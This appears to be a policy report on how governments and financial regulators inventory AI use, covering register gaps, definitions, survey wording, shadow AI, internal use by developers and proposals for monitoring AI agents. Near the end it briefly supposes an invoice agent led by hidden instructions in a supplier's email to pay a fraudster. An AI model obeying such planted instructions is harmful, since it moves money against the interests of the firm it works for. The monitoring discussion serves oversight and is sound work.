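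The public can read most of the database, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see that section, and its entries contain less information. AI for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, goes into national registers instead. Police and border agencies have good reason for some secrecy, since a smuggler could use a detailed description of a risk model to avoid detection. But a person wrongly flagged by such a model can't learn from the public database that the model exists.

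The 2024 text also addresses the incentive to choose a low rating. If a company concludes that its product poses no significant risk despite falling within a listed high-risk area, it must still register the product and give its reasons, which outsiders could then challenge. In the Dutch audit, a low rating needed no public explanation.

In May 2025 the Dutch government told the Eerste Kamer that public bodies would have to register high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Dutch register will therefore probably depend on political promises for at least a year longer than ministers expected when they decided against a national law.

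### Why entries are missing

Public bodies probably leave algorithms out of registers for reasons beyond the most obvious one, the lack of a penalty. US law has required the inventory since 2022, yet GAO found gaps or errors in most of the lists it examined. In the UK, the announcement that the standard would be mandatory produced few records in 2024, but the number of records nearly quadrupled between January 2025 and April 2026. By then a parliamentary committee was asking about compliance and departments had a publication deadline. DSIT had also told the committee that it needed to strengthen the "stick" of central controls, so several kinds of pressure may have helped.

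Registration also takes up the time of staff who have other work. The Dutch social affairs ministry, the Ministerie van SZW, said in 2025 that its organisations were short of technical staff who could write entries, and that they also needed these staff to modernise old computer systems. Fining a small municipality would not solve a shortage of this kind. According to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes*, Andries Kok, a director of the municipalities' association, said that many municipalities were still doing nothing, but he did not favour a duty to register.

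Invalidating decisions made with undisclosed algorithms might work better than a fine. The Dutch senators who misquoted the 5% also described a French law that requires public authorities to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them. As the senators understood it, the decision is invalid if the authority doesn't tell them. Under such a rule, anyone refused a benefit has a reason to check whether an algorithm was involved, whereas few people will search a national register for an algorithm they've never heard of.

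Some systems are missing because they fall outside a register's definitions, and leaving them out can be reasonable. A third of the systems in the Dutch audit had ended, and many others were early experiments. But each organisation decides for itself how to classify its systems, and it has to register high-risk ones sooner and meet stricter rules for them later. A register with few high-risk entries could mean that government uses little risky AI or that officials rate their systems leniently.

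Some organisations don't know what AI they have. In the Dutch audit, outside suppliers had provided 83 of the 287 active systems. One organisation told the auditors that it could realistically acquire AI without knowing, because so much software now contains it. A few could not rule out having AI of the kinds that the EU was about to ban.

Staff may also know a tool without realising that it belongs in a register. In June 2026 the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) responded to a study of software that picks out applications or files for closer checks. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the ministry's response, reports that organisations may not recognise all of their tools as risk selection. Choosing files because the applicants fit a profile is clearly risk selection and choosing every tenth file is clearly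 not, but many real tools are harder to classify. The organisations in the study also did not mention risk selection in their decisions, so the people affected would not have known to ask about it.

In the Dutch audit, however, the organisations themselves listed the 411 systems that were not in the register, so somebody there knew about them by 2024. Ignorance therefore can't explain most of the gap. It is more likely that these systems didn't have to be registered, that nobody had got round to it, or that somebody preferred not to register them.

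Reluctance to disclose is the hardest explanation to test, because an organisation that wants to keep a tool secret can give one of the other reasons. Both countries allow some secrecy. The UK guidance allows exemptions where publication could endanger health and safety, hamper law enforcement, harm commercial interests or help people "game" a process. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government acknowledged that fraudsters could change their behaviour if they knew what a risk profile contained. It suggested that organisations could publish an entry without the sensitive indicators, and said it expected them to be able to justify anything they withheld.

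Some organisations already publish entries for tools of this kind. The UK agency that oversees vehicle safety tests has a record for the tool that helps it choose which garages to visit. The Dutch register has an entry for a model that selects which health workers' applications for re-registration to check more closely. A garage owner can learn from the UK record that the agency uses a risk rating without learning how to get a low one. The risk of gaming is therefore a good reason to leave out details, but rarely the whole entry.

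An auditor could find out which explanation matters most by searching one organisation's contracts and software for unlisted systems and asking the staff responsible why each was missing. In 2025 the Dutch interior ministry asked central government's internal auditors to test the register's quality and completeness. If the auditors only compare the register with lists that organisations supply, as the Court of Audit did, they too will miss any AI that the organisations don't know they have.

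## How definitions and self-reporting change the count

An auditor who searched an organisation's software for unlisted AI would still have to decide what counts as AI. Most legal definitions are similar. Aspen Digital's handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) sorts them into four families and finds that nearly every existing or proposed law uses a variant of one of these. But small differences in wording can determine whether ordinary business software counts, and an overseer's additional counting rules can change the total even more.

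### Four definitions and four pieces of software

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, suggestion, decision or piece of text. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same definition. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), software can infer by learning from data or by reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded. Software that only follows fixed rules written by people does not count as AI.

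US federal agencies use the definition of AI in section 238(g) of the 2019 defence act, under which a system has to meet just one of five overlapping descriptions. One description covers systems that learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, and another covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition or planning. But staff may never read the statute. The Department of the Interior's *AI Glossary* (2025) paraphrases it as machines doing tasks that typically require human intelligence "and that can learn and adapt from data". The "and" makes learning a requirement, so an employee could leave out a planning system that doesn't learn, though the statute might cover it.

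The 2024 UK survey defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines. The NAIC's draft covered any machine-based system that produces predictions or recommendations, even if it doesn't learn or infer. The table applies each definition to four common kinds of software.

| Software | OECD and EU | US section 238(g) | UK survey, 2024 | NAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pricing model | Disputed | Probably | Some firms counted such models | Yes |
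| Rules engine | Only if it reasons from encoded expertise | Probably not | Arguable | Arguable |
| Email filter trained on examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a rules engine counts as AI is uncertain because the term covers different kinds of program. A program that rejects every applicant under 18 applies one fixed rule. An early medical expert system combined many rules to diagnose a patient from their symptoms, and the Commission counts that as AI. In the United States, a rules engine that schedules inspections might fit the definition's wording on planning, but OMB's 2024 memorandum excluded systems that only follow rules set by people.

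The linear model matters more to insurers. An insurer calculates the model's factors from past claims, so on a plain reading the model infers from data. The Commission's guidelines exclude systems that "accelerate and approximate" traditional methods "such as linear or logistic regression", saying that these systems don't go beyond basic data processing. It is unclear whether this excludes regression itself or only software that speeds it up. The Irish civil liberties group ICCL argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression is covered when it helps make decisions about people. That seems the better reading, because the Commission justifies the exclusion by describing systems that adjust their computing performance, while a pricing model changes what people pay. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the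 matter.

InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey* reports that only a minority of the auto insurers the NAIC surveyed said they used AI for underwriting, rating or loss prevention. Auto insurers have long set rates with linear models, so most respondents probably did not count those models as AI. Under version 5.0 of the NAIC's supplement, which includes linear models, many of the same companies would have to report AI in rating even if their systems had not changed.

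### One insurer, five totals

Suppose a health insurer has licensed one chatbot for six departments. Marketing, customer service and personnel use it to draft documents. The legal department uses it to summarise reports, IT uses it to write code, and the claims department uses it to suggest how much of a bill to pay. The insurer also runs three fraud models on one platform, each detecting a different kind of false claim. It built its own linear pricing model, and its email software has AI features. Two projects are in development, and a pilot ended last year.

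The totals below rest on these assumptions:

- For the UK surveys, the insurer counts only AI in operation, includes the linear model and forgets the email features. The 2024 column counts use cases, and the 2026 column counts systems.
- For the US federal column, the insurer follows the rules as if it were an agency. It reports email and five of the chatbot's uses on the separate list of common commercial uses, and gives the claims use its own entry.
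- For the NAIC, three of the six departments match rows in the grid, and the insurer enters the chatbot in each of those rows.
- For the EU, the high-risk duties already apply. They cover pricing for individuals' health insurance, but not the insurer's other uses.

| AI at the insurer | UK 2024 | UK 2026 | US federal, individual entries | NAIC, systems in the grid | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
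| Chatbot in six departments | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Three fraud models | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear pricing model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| AI in email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two projects in development | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Retired pilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **3** | **8** | **5** | **0 or 1** |

Each of the five totals is correct under its own rules. If a regulator switched from counting use cases to counting systems between two editions of a survey, this insurer's total would fall from ten to three even though its AI had not changed. The retired pilot appears in the federal column because OMB has agencies report a retired use once more in the following year's inventory. The federal total would drop to seven the year after that.

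Other assumptions are just as reasonable. If the insurer treated fraud detection as a single purpose, the 2024 UK total would be eight and the federal total six. If it sold car insurance instead of health insurance, the EU total would be zero, regardless of how the court ruled on linear models. The email features add nothing to any of the totals, although they may be the only AI on the list that every employee uses.

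### A simple model of the count

Several things have to go right before a use of AI reaches a published list. A rough model multiplies them together:

reported uses = actual uses × share at organisations that answer × share the compiler knows about × share judged in scope × share disclosed

Each share applies to the uses left after the previous step. Suppose a sector has 10,000 uses of AI. If the organisations that answer account for 80% of them, 8,000 remain. The people who compile the lists know about 70% of those, or 5,600, and judge half of them to be in scope, which leaves 2,800. They disclose 90% of these, so the inventory contains 2,520 uses, about a quarter of the actual total, even though no share was below 50%.

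If the overseer clarifies its definition and the in-scope share rises from 0.50 to 0.85, the inventory grows to 4,284 uses, a 70% increase (0.85 ÷ 0.50 = 1.7) without any new AI use. The US federal inventory grew by about 69% in 2025, partly because NASA began listing research it had previously left out.

Smaller changes can also compound. If each of the four shares rose by a tenth of its value, the count would rise by 46%. But if actual use doubled, mostly through software updates that nobody noticed, and the share known to compilers fell from 0.70 to 0.35, the count would stay the same.

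The model leaves out overcounting, as when agencies listed statistical programming languages as AI. It also works only if "use" means the same thing on both sides of the equation, and the example of the invented insurer shows that this is hard to achieve.

An overseer could estimate some of the shares by counting who replied and by giving every organisation the same dozen borderline cases to see which ones they would report. The share that compilers know about is the hardest to estimate, but two separate searches would help. If a bank's departments list 60 uses, its purchasing records show 50, and 30 appear in both, the departments found 60% of the uses in the purchasing records. If they also found 60% of all uses, the bank has about 100. That estimate would be too low if both searches tended to find the same conspicuous systems and miss the obscure ones.

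### The Census Bureau's new question

A change to a US survey shows how much wording matters. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and receives about 20,000 replies each time. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it replaced those words with "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December.

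The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that measured adoption rose from about 10% under the old question to 17% under the new one, a 70% increase. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that adoption under the old wording had grown by 68% in the year to September. The new wording therefore raised the figure by about as much as a year of actual adoption had. The rate then stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). This stability also suggests that the jump came from the question.

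Researchers can't make the old figures comparable by multiplying them all by 1.7, because each industry would need its own correction, and each size of firm might too. Among five large industries that Allen examined, the increase ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing. In percentage points, however, the increase was larger in professional services (10.6) than in manufacturing (7.5).

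The new question may still miss a lot of AI use. The main European survey names eight AI technologies and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. In Europe, the share of firms answering yes is on average five times the share that use AI in production. The St. Louis Fed calculated that the same ratio would have put US adoption at about 34% in early 2025, twice the rate measured with the new question later that year. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as the European survey does, explained little of the difference. A list of named technologies may remind people of AI they would otherwise forget. If so, the NAIC's grid of business areas should reveal more AI use than a single open question.

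### Why adoption surveys disagree

Surveys of the same country in the same few months can produce very different rates of AI use. Allen compared three US surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, adds an employment-weighted version of the Census figure.

| Survey, late 2025 | Who answered | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses | 18% | Firms that use AI |
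| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Businesses | 32% | Roughly, the share of workers at firms that use AI |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | 41% | Workers who use generative AI for work |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | 54% | Share of workers at firms that use language models |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | 78% | Share of workers at firms that use AI |

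Allen thinks the biggest reason for the differences is probably what each survey counts and whom it samples. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but have 56% of the jobs, so counting firms can give a very different result from counting workers. The same is true of counting firms and counting premiums in EIOPA's survey.

Weighting explains only part of the difference. It raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap with the 78% from executives. Allen offers other explanations. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, and 10% to 11% of Census respondents answered "do not know". Census respondents may also count only substantial uses of AI. Executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

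An executive who says their firm uses AI may be describing very light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. But nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and their own use averaged 1.5 hours a week. A supervisor who took the 69% as a measure of how much firms depend on AI would be badly misled.

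### The UK government's adoption survey

The UK government published its own survey of AI adoption on 29 October 2026, three days after the Bank of England's report on financial firms. Interviewers spoke to 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that 32% of businesses used AI, up from 16% a year earlier. The share was 52% among larger firms.

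The same article puts adoption in finance at 39%, but 86% of respondents to the Bank's survey used AI. Both figures could be right because they describe different groups of firms. The government weighted its first survey, in 2025, to match the population of businesses by size and sector, so small firms such as local insurance brokers would count heavily. The Bank relied on volunteers, and large banks and insurers were well represented among them in 2024.

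According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), the report on the first survey, interviewers used a commercial database to call private businesses with at least five employees, leaving out sectors such as health and education. They deliberately called more firms in sectors likely to use AI, and weighting then corrected for this. It also corrected for firm size, so the 318 large firms interviewed counted as only 62.

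Weighting can't correct for every difference between firms that answered and firms that didn't. Only 9% of the 38,983 businesses called completed an interview. During testing, some people felt the survey wasn't relevant to them because their business didn't use AI, so the researchers sensibly took AI out of the introduction. Otherwise, those people might have hung up, leaving too many AI users in the sample. A regulator that titles its questionnaire "AI survey" risks the same bias.

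The survey's glossary also gave robotic process automation as an example of agentic AI, although much of that software just repeats fixed steps, such as copying figures from one program to another. Under the EU's guidelines, software that only follows fixed rules isn't AI. The glossary's example probably had little effect on the 2025 total, because only 7% of businesses using AI reported using agentic AI.

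The rise from 16% to 32% is very unlikely to be due to chance, because each survey had about 3,500 interviews. Official statistics also show a rise. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, found that among businesses with ten or more employees, the share using AI almost tripled between autumn 2023 and June 2026.

### Staff use that employers don't know about

The DSIT researchers asked to speak to the person responsible for technology, and acknowledged that the survey would therefore miss "shadow AI", which staff use without their employer's knowledge or approval. For example, if an employee pasted a customer's complaint into a chatbot on a personal account, the person answering the survey would not know to report it.

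Researchers once thought shadow AI might explain why surveys of workers found much more AI use than surveys of firms. Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed now attribute most of that gap to the old Census question. Allen also doubts that shadow AI is still a major reason for the differences, because executives themselves report high adoption.

Some US workers probably use generative AI at firms that have not reported using language models. According to the US figures, 41% of workers use generative AI for work, and 54% work at firms that use language models. If all the users worked at those firms, about three-quarters of the staff there would have to use it, which seems high. In the 2025 UK survey, businesses with AI estimated that 30% of their staff used it, on average. If half the staff at the US firms with language models used generative AI, they would account for 27 of the 41 percentage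 points, and the other 14 would work at firms that had not reported using them. The comparison is rough, because the surveys asked about slightly different technologies and the UK businesses were mostly small. Some executives may also have reported a chatbot simply as "AI" rather than as a language model.

Shadow AI matters more for an inventory than for an adoption rate. A firm with one approved tool already answers "yes" to a survey, so secret use doesn't change the result, but an inventory is supposed to list each use. Suppose a bank has approved a chatbot for drafting letters, and ten loan officers also use their own accounts to summarise applications. The bank's survey answer is still correct, but its inventory omits the loan officers' use, which a supervisor would most want to see.

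Only ten employees have the missing information, so a better definition wouldn't help the bank. The bank could ask staff anonymously or check which AI websites they visit from office computers, but the check would miss what they do on their own phones. Staff are also more likely to answer honestly if admitting to a useful tool leads to an approved version of it rather than a warning.

### Reasons to overstate and understate

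Organisations that know about their AI may still have reasons to misreport it. Allen suggests that this bias has changed direction. When generative AI first became popular, firms worried about security and may have understated their use. Now senior leaders may feel pressure to show that they have adopted it.

When a regulated firm reports an AI use to its supervisor, it can face more questions, and a high-risk label can bring extra duties. Insurers that answered the NAIC's auto survey said they were avoiding controversial uses of AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet. That may well be true, but they were answering regulators who can examine how they treat customers.

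A government agency under instructions to speed up its use of AI has a reason to list many uses, but the cost of the safeguards gives it a reason to label few of them high-impact. OMB also encourages longer lists by telling agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when they are unsure whether to report a use.

Firms also have more ordinary reasons to leave AI uses out of an inventory. A federal entry can require more than 20 fields, so an official who has to report 50 small tools by a deadline may count several of them as one.

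### The inventories compared

Requiring organisations to answer mainly raises the share that reply, but their staff may still be unaware of AI hidden in purchased software. The table compares the main inventories on this and other points.

| Inventory | Power to compel | Unit | Coverage | Checking | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA survey | None; voluntary | Use case (2024), system (2026) | 196 firms in 2026; share unknown | Self-report | Totals |
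| EIOPA survey | Apparently none | Insurer and use case | About 80% of premiums; far fewer of the firms | Self-report | Totals |
| DORA register | EU law | Service and business function | Most financial firms, but no field for AI | Supervisors check data quality | None |
| NAIC surveys | Examination powers | Insurer | Mostly large insurers in 9 to 16 states | Self-report | Totals |
| NAIC supplement | Examination powers, where a state uses it | System, model and use case | Selected insurers in 12 pilot states | Examiners can ask for evidence | None for individual insurers |
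| ASIC review | Request from the licensing regulator | Use case | 23 selected firms | ASIC compared AI use with policies | Totals and anonymous cases |
| Firms' own lists, Australia and Singapore | Supervisory expectation | Tool and use case in Australia | All regulated firms, in principle | Supervisors can ask to see them | None |
| US federal inventory | Statute and OMB rules | Use case | Most civilian agencies; common uses listed separately | OMB, auditors and outside researchers | Individual entries |
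| FDA device list | Authorisation needed to sell | Authorisation | Devices the FDA identified as AI; no data on use | FDA reviews each device | Individual entries |
| US hospital survey | None; voluntary | Hospital | About half of non-federal acute care hospitals | Self-report | Totals |
| Dutch register | Political promises | Algorithm | At most 18% of central government AI in use in the 2024 audit | Ministry checks entries; auditors compared lists | Individual entries |
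| UK transparency records | Government policy for central bodies | Tool | 125 records in April 2026; share unknown | No full list to compare with | Individual entries |
| California inventory | State law | High-risk decision system | State agencies | Depends on agencies' own classification | Report to the legislature |
| EU high-risk database | EU law, but duties postponed | System, plus use by public bodies | Not yet measurable | Outsiders can challenge published reasons | Mostly public; police and border entries restricted |

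## Could inventories track the spread of frontier AI capabilities?

Most AI inventories record whether an organisation uses AI and what for. That is enough to find a bank's credit models, but not to track frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Two banks could both list an "AI assistant for invoices". At one, a two-year-old model reads each invoice and suggests an account code. At the other, the newest model on the market reads each invoice, emails the supplier with queries and makes the payment. To track how capabilities spread from developers to the organisations that use them, a regulator needs to be able to tell these two uses apart.

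### Five facts about each system

To do that, the overseer would need to know:

- which model the system runs on, and which version;
- what it may do without a person's approval;
- which other systems it can reach, such as payment software or customer records;
- how heavily the organisation uses it;
- when any of these last changed.

The model's name isn't enough to judge risk, which also depends on what the system is allowed to do, as the OCC tells its examiners. The amount of use matters too. An agent that gets one payment in a thousand wrong will make about one mistake every eight years at a firm that pays ten invoices a month, and ten a month at a firm that pays 10,000.

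Most of these facts would also appear on the "agent card" proposed in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The card would describe the underlying system, the particular agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for the agent. Existing forms collect much less information than this.

| Fact | US federal form, 2025 | UK survey, 2026 | DORA register | NAIC supplement, version 5.0 |
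|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Vendor's name | Totals for suppliers | Supplier's name, sometimes the developer's | Version and developer, for high-risk models |
| Actions without approval | No field | Four levels, as shares of firms | No field | Whether a high-risk model decides or only advises |
| Systems it can reach | Name of the approved IT system, if any | Not in the published results | Business function and sensitivity of data | Types of data it uses |
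| Amount of use | No field | Number of systems | Yearly cost of the contract | Number of systems and models |
| Last change | Start date and current stage | New edition every two years | Contract dates | Last test date |

The NAIC's supplement comes closest to tracking the spread of frontier AI capabilities, but only for models that the insurer itself rates high-risk. It asks for a version, but the insurer could give the version of a vendor's claims software, which may not reveal the language model inside.

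The UK survey has the best question on autonomy, but nobody outside the regulators knows which two firms have broadly autonomous agents. Journalists have found out a little about named firms. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. This does not show what their agents may do elsewhere, such as in software development.

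None of the four forms has a field that would separate ten invoices a month from 10,000.

### The order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Agencies such as the Defense Department had six months to phase it out, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had refused to let customers use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The order was an unplanned test of the federal inventory, because agencies had to find every place they used one company's models. The test came at a good time for the inventory, because the deadline for agencies to publish their 2025 lists had passed only a month earlier.

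FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that about half of the 20 agency inventories its reporters searched mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The inventories showed that NASA had a pilot chatbot at one space centre and planned another, and that the Office of Personnel Management was trying out Claude for summaries, drafting and "decision support". The reporters could then ask each agency what would happen to the tool. The public could not have learned this so quickly without the inventories.

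But the reporters thought their count was almost certainly too low. A Treasury spokesman told them that roughly 100 of the department's engineers had been using Anthropic's products to write code, yet Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude. Treasury may have followed the rules, because code generation, like drafting and summarising, is among the 20 common uses that agencies can report together. These are the tasks most office workers use frontier models for, so the rule hides the technology's most widespread use.

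In OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small agency that rules on workplace safety disputes, answered yes or no for each of the 20 common uses listed. For improving written text, it entered "Microsoft 365 apps" and 1–100 licences. An official searching for Claude couldn't tell from this entry which model improves the text, or whether two people use it or ninety.

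The vendor field is little better, because it can omit the company that developed the underlying model. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed Andesite AI as the vendor of a cybersecurity tool that accessed Claude through Amazon's cloud, so a search for "Anthropic" among the vendors would have missed it. Reporters found the tool only because the department had described how it accessed Claude, including the companies involved, which the form did not require.

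The government-wide file has the same weakness. Government Executive counted 102 entries that used a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that mentioned Claude, mostly from the State Department and HHS. These are 2.8% and 0.7% of the 3,611 entries, but the percentages don't measure how much each tool was used. The State Department's internal chatbot, which included Claude among several models, had thousands of users, while no entry naming Claude covered Treasury's 100 engineers. OMB also last updated the file more than six weeks after the order, and some agencies may have changed their entries by then.

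"Copilot" doesn't identify a model either, because it is Microsoft's name for a family of products, some of which have offered both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether any of the 102 entries involved Claude. The law firm Taft saw the same difficulty for government contractors. Its *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* advised them to look for Claude inside other vendors' software, including developer tools and "AI copilots".

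Contract records could have helped, but OMB made them harder to use. FedManager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases* reports that the 2025 form stopped asking for procurement identifiers, which link a tool to its contract, and asked for the vendor instead. Spending data would also have been misleading, because Anthropic had offered its services to each agency for $1 a year, so an agency with thousands of users could have paid the same as one with none.

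HHS has the longest inventory of any agency, but after switching off its main Claude service, it still had to tell its divisions' technology chiefs to work out which other systems depended on Anthropic. An official relying on the federal inventory alone would have had a good first list but would have missed at least Treasury's engineers.

### How old the information is

UK regulators published survey results on 21 November 2024 and 26 October 2026, 23 months apart. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* used the 2024 adoption rate, which was 11 percentage points lower than the 2026 rate.

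The US inventory is annual and slow. Agencies had until 2 December 2025 to publish their lists, but the administration moved the deadline to 28 January 2026 because of a 43-day government shutdown, according to FedScoop. Agencies had to send the lists to OMB by 22 December, and OMB last updated the combined file 113 days later, on 14 April. If OMB keeps to that schedule, a tool that an agency started using just after Christmas 2025 might not appear in the combined file until spring 2027. OMB encourages agencies to update their own public lists in the meantime, but generally doesn't require it.

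Models change much faster than this. NASA listed both chatbots as using Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic first released in June 2024. By the time NASA's list was due, Anthropic had released Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. A reader can't tell whether NASA was still using the old model or nobody had updated the entry. If a developer releases a new version every four months and a bank's software switches to it automatically, the bank will run six versions between two UK surveys but report only one of them when asked for its current model.

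A developer can change how a model behaves without renaming it, and a software vendor can replace one model with another in a product that looks the same to its users. Whittlestone and Clark noted in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that companies keep updating their AI systems, so a government that has checked a system once needs to check it again. But a bank that hasn't heard about a change can't report it, however often its supervisor asks.

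Financial authorities collect data on AI adoption infrequently. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, drew on a survey of authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation for its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often.

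### Models that stay inside the developer

Even a perfect inventory of AI use at banks, hospitals and government agencies would miss the first users of a frontier model, who work for the company that built it. Developers use their newest models for their own research and programming before customers can buy them, and may never sell some of them. None of the inventories in finance, health or government covers this internal use, because AI companies are not banks, insurers or federal agencies.

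*The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for officials to have warning of systems that can automate AI research before developers build them. It recommends that developers report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware, and that employees who speak up have legal protection. A bank inventory would come too late to give that warning, because it could at best show the capability months later, after the developer had turned it into a product.

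Three recent laws give governments some information from developers, but none requires an inventory of internal use. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, goes furthest. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state would learn how a developer assesses the risk, but not necessarily how many agents the developer runs or what those agents can access.

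The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the market. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's threshold for systemic risk. But the Act's introductory text suggests that the duties don't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, provided that those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An incident during internal use might have to be reported, but ordinary internal use would not.

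### What developers' own data leave out

Developers know far more than any regulator about some aspects of their customers' AI use. When a bank sends a request to a rented model, the company running the model can record the exact version, the time and the length of the answer. Some developers publish summaries of usage data. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, sorts samples of Claude conversations by the kind of work involved.

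AI developers usually don't know how a model's output is used. A request to summarise a medical record looks much the same whether a student is practising or an official is about to decide a disability claim. The developer can't see whether the official reads the original record, whether the applicant can appeal, or who is responsible if the summary leaves out a diagnosis. A good inventory entry includes all of this. Supervisors mostly need to find where AI affects consequential decisions, and one refused claim may matter more than ten thousand drafted emails. This is the strongest reason to keep inventories even if usage data improve.

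| Source | Model and version | Amount of use | Decision affected | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' usage data | Exact | Exact | A guess from the text | Models that customers download and run themselves |
| Cloud and supplier records | Sometimes | Computing power bought | No | Firms' own computers |
| Agent identifiers | If the agent card includes them | Countable by the services that agents contact | Partly | Agents without an identifier |
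| Inventories | Seldom | Seldom | Yes | AI that the organisation doesn't know it has |

Business customers also limit what developers can see. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud companies promise not to keep logs of customers' requests, partly to protect trade secrets. When they wrote, Google's promise allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours. A regulator who asked for last year's usage records would find much of the data gone.

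Cloud companies could also notice large deployments, even when a firm has downloaded a free model, because running thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power and most businesses rent it. The cloud company would still have to work out whether the computers were running agents or something else, and it would miss an agent that can approve loans but needs little computing power. DORA registers would show which financial firms rent from that company, but not what they run there.

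Indirect evidence is easier to collect but can mislead. The Financial Stability Board tracked AI patents as a share of all patent applications by the largest US banks. The share grew for much of the past decade, then levelled off over the last three years, while generative AI was spreading through finance. A supervisor relying only on patents might have concluded that banks were losing interest in AI.

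Researchers can also infer AI use from outages. The board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices, so some traders were probably relying on it. This method doesn't depend on anyone reporting their use, but it can't identify the traders and works only when there is an outage.

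### Proposals for monitoring AI

Whittlestone and Clark made an early case for governments to collect such information themselves. Clark worked at Anthropic at the time. They distinguished measurement (gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something) from monitoring (repeating the measurement so that changes become visible). Their suggested pilot projects included tracking the use of AI for particular economic tasks and monitoring adoption or spending by sector. They predicted that if governments did nothing, new uses of AI would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried laws, and companies would pay for measurements that suited their own interests.

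They would also limit governments to analysing what is commercially available and to seeking no more information from a company than an ordinary customer could get, which now looks too strict. This limit works for testing a product. They cite a US standards agency that tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant differences in how well the systems worked for different demographic groups. But no customer can find out which of a bank's systems are allowed to start payments, or what a developer is running internally. A government has to ask the bank or the developer for those facts, and probably needs the power to require an answer.

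Later proposals concentrate on agents, which can leave better records than people do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design an agent to record its actions automatically, although agents still act too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Chan and colleagues proposed three ways to use agents' capacity for record-keeping. An identifier would accompany an agent's requests, so that a bank receiving a payment instruction could tell that an agent had sent it. Real-time monitoring would let the company running the agent stop it when it broke a clear rule, such as a spending limit. Activity logs would let investigators later reconstruct what had happened.

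Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudulent supplier. If the payment carried an identifier, the bank could look up the agent card and contact the company running the agent, which could shut the agent down. The logs might show that the supplier's email contained hidden instructions. An inventory entry written the previous December would have shown only that the firm used AI for invoices. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support standards for identifiers before agents become common.

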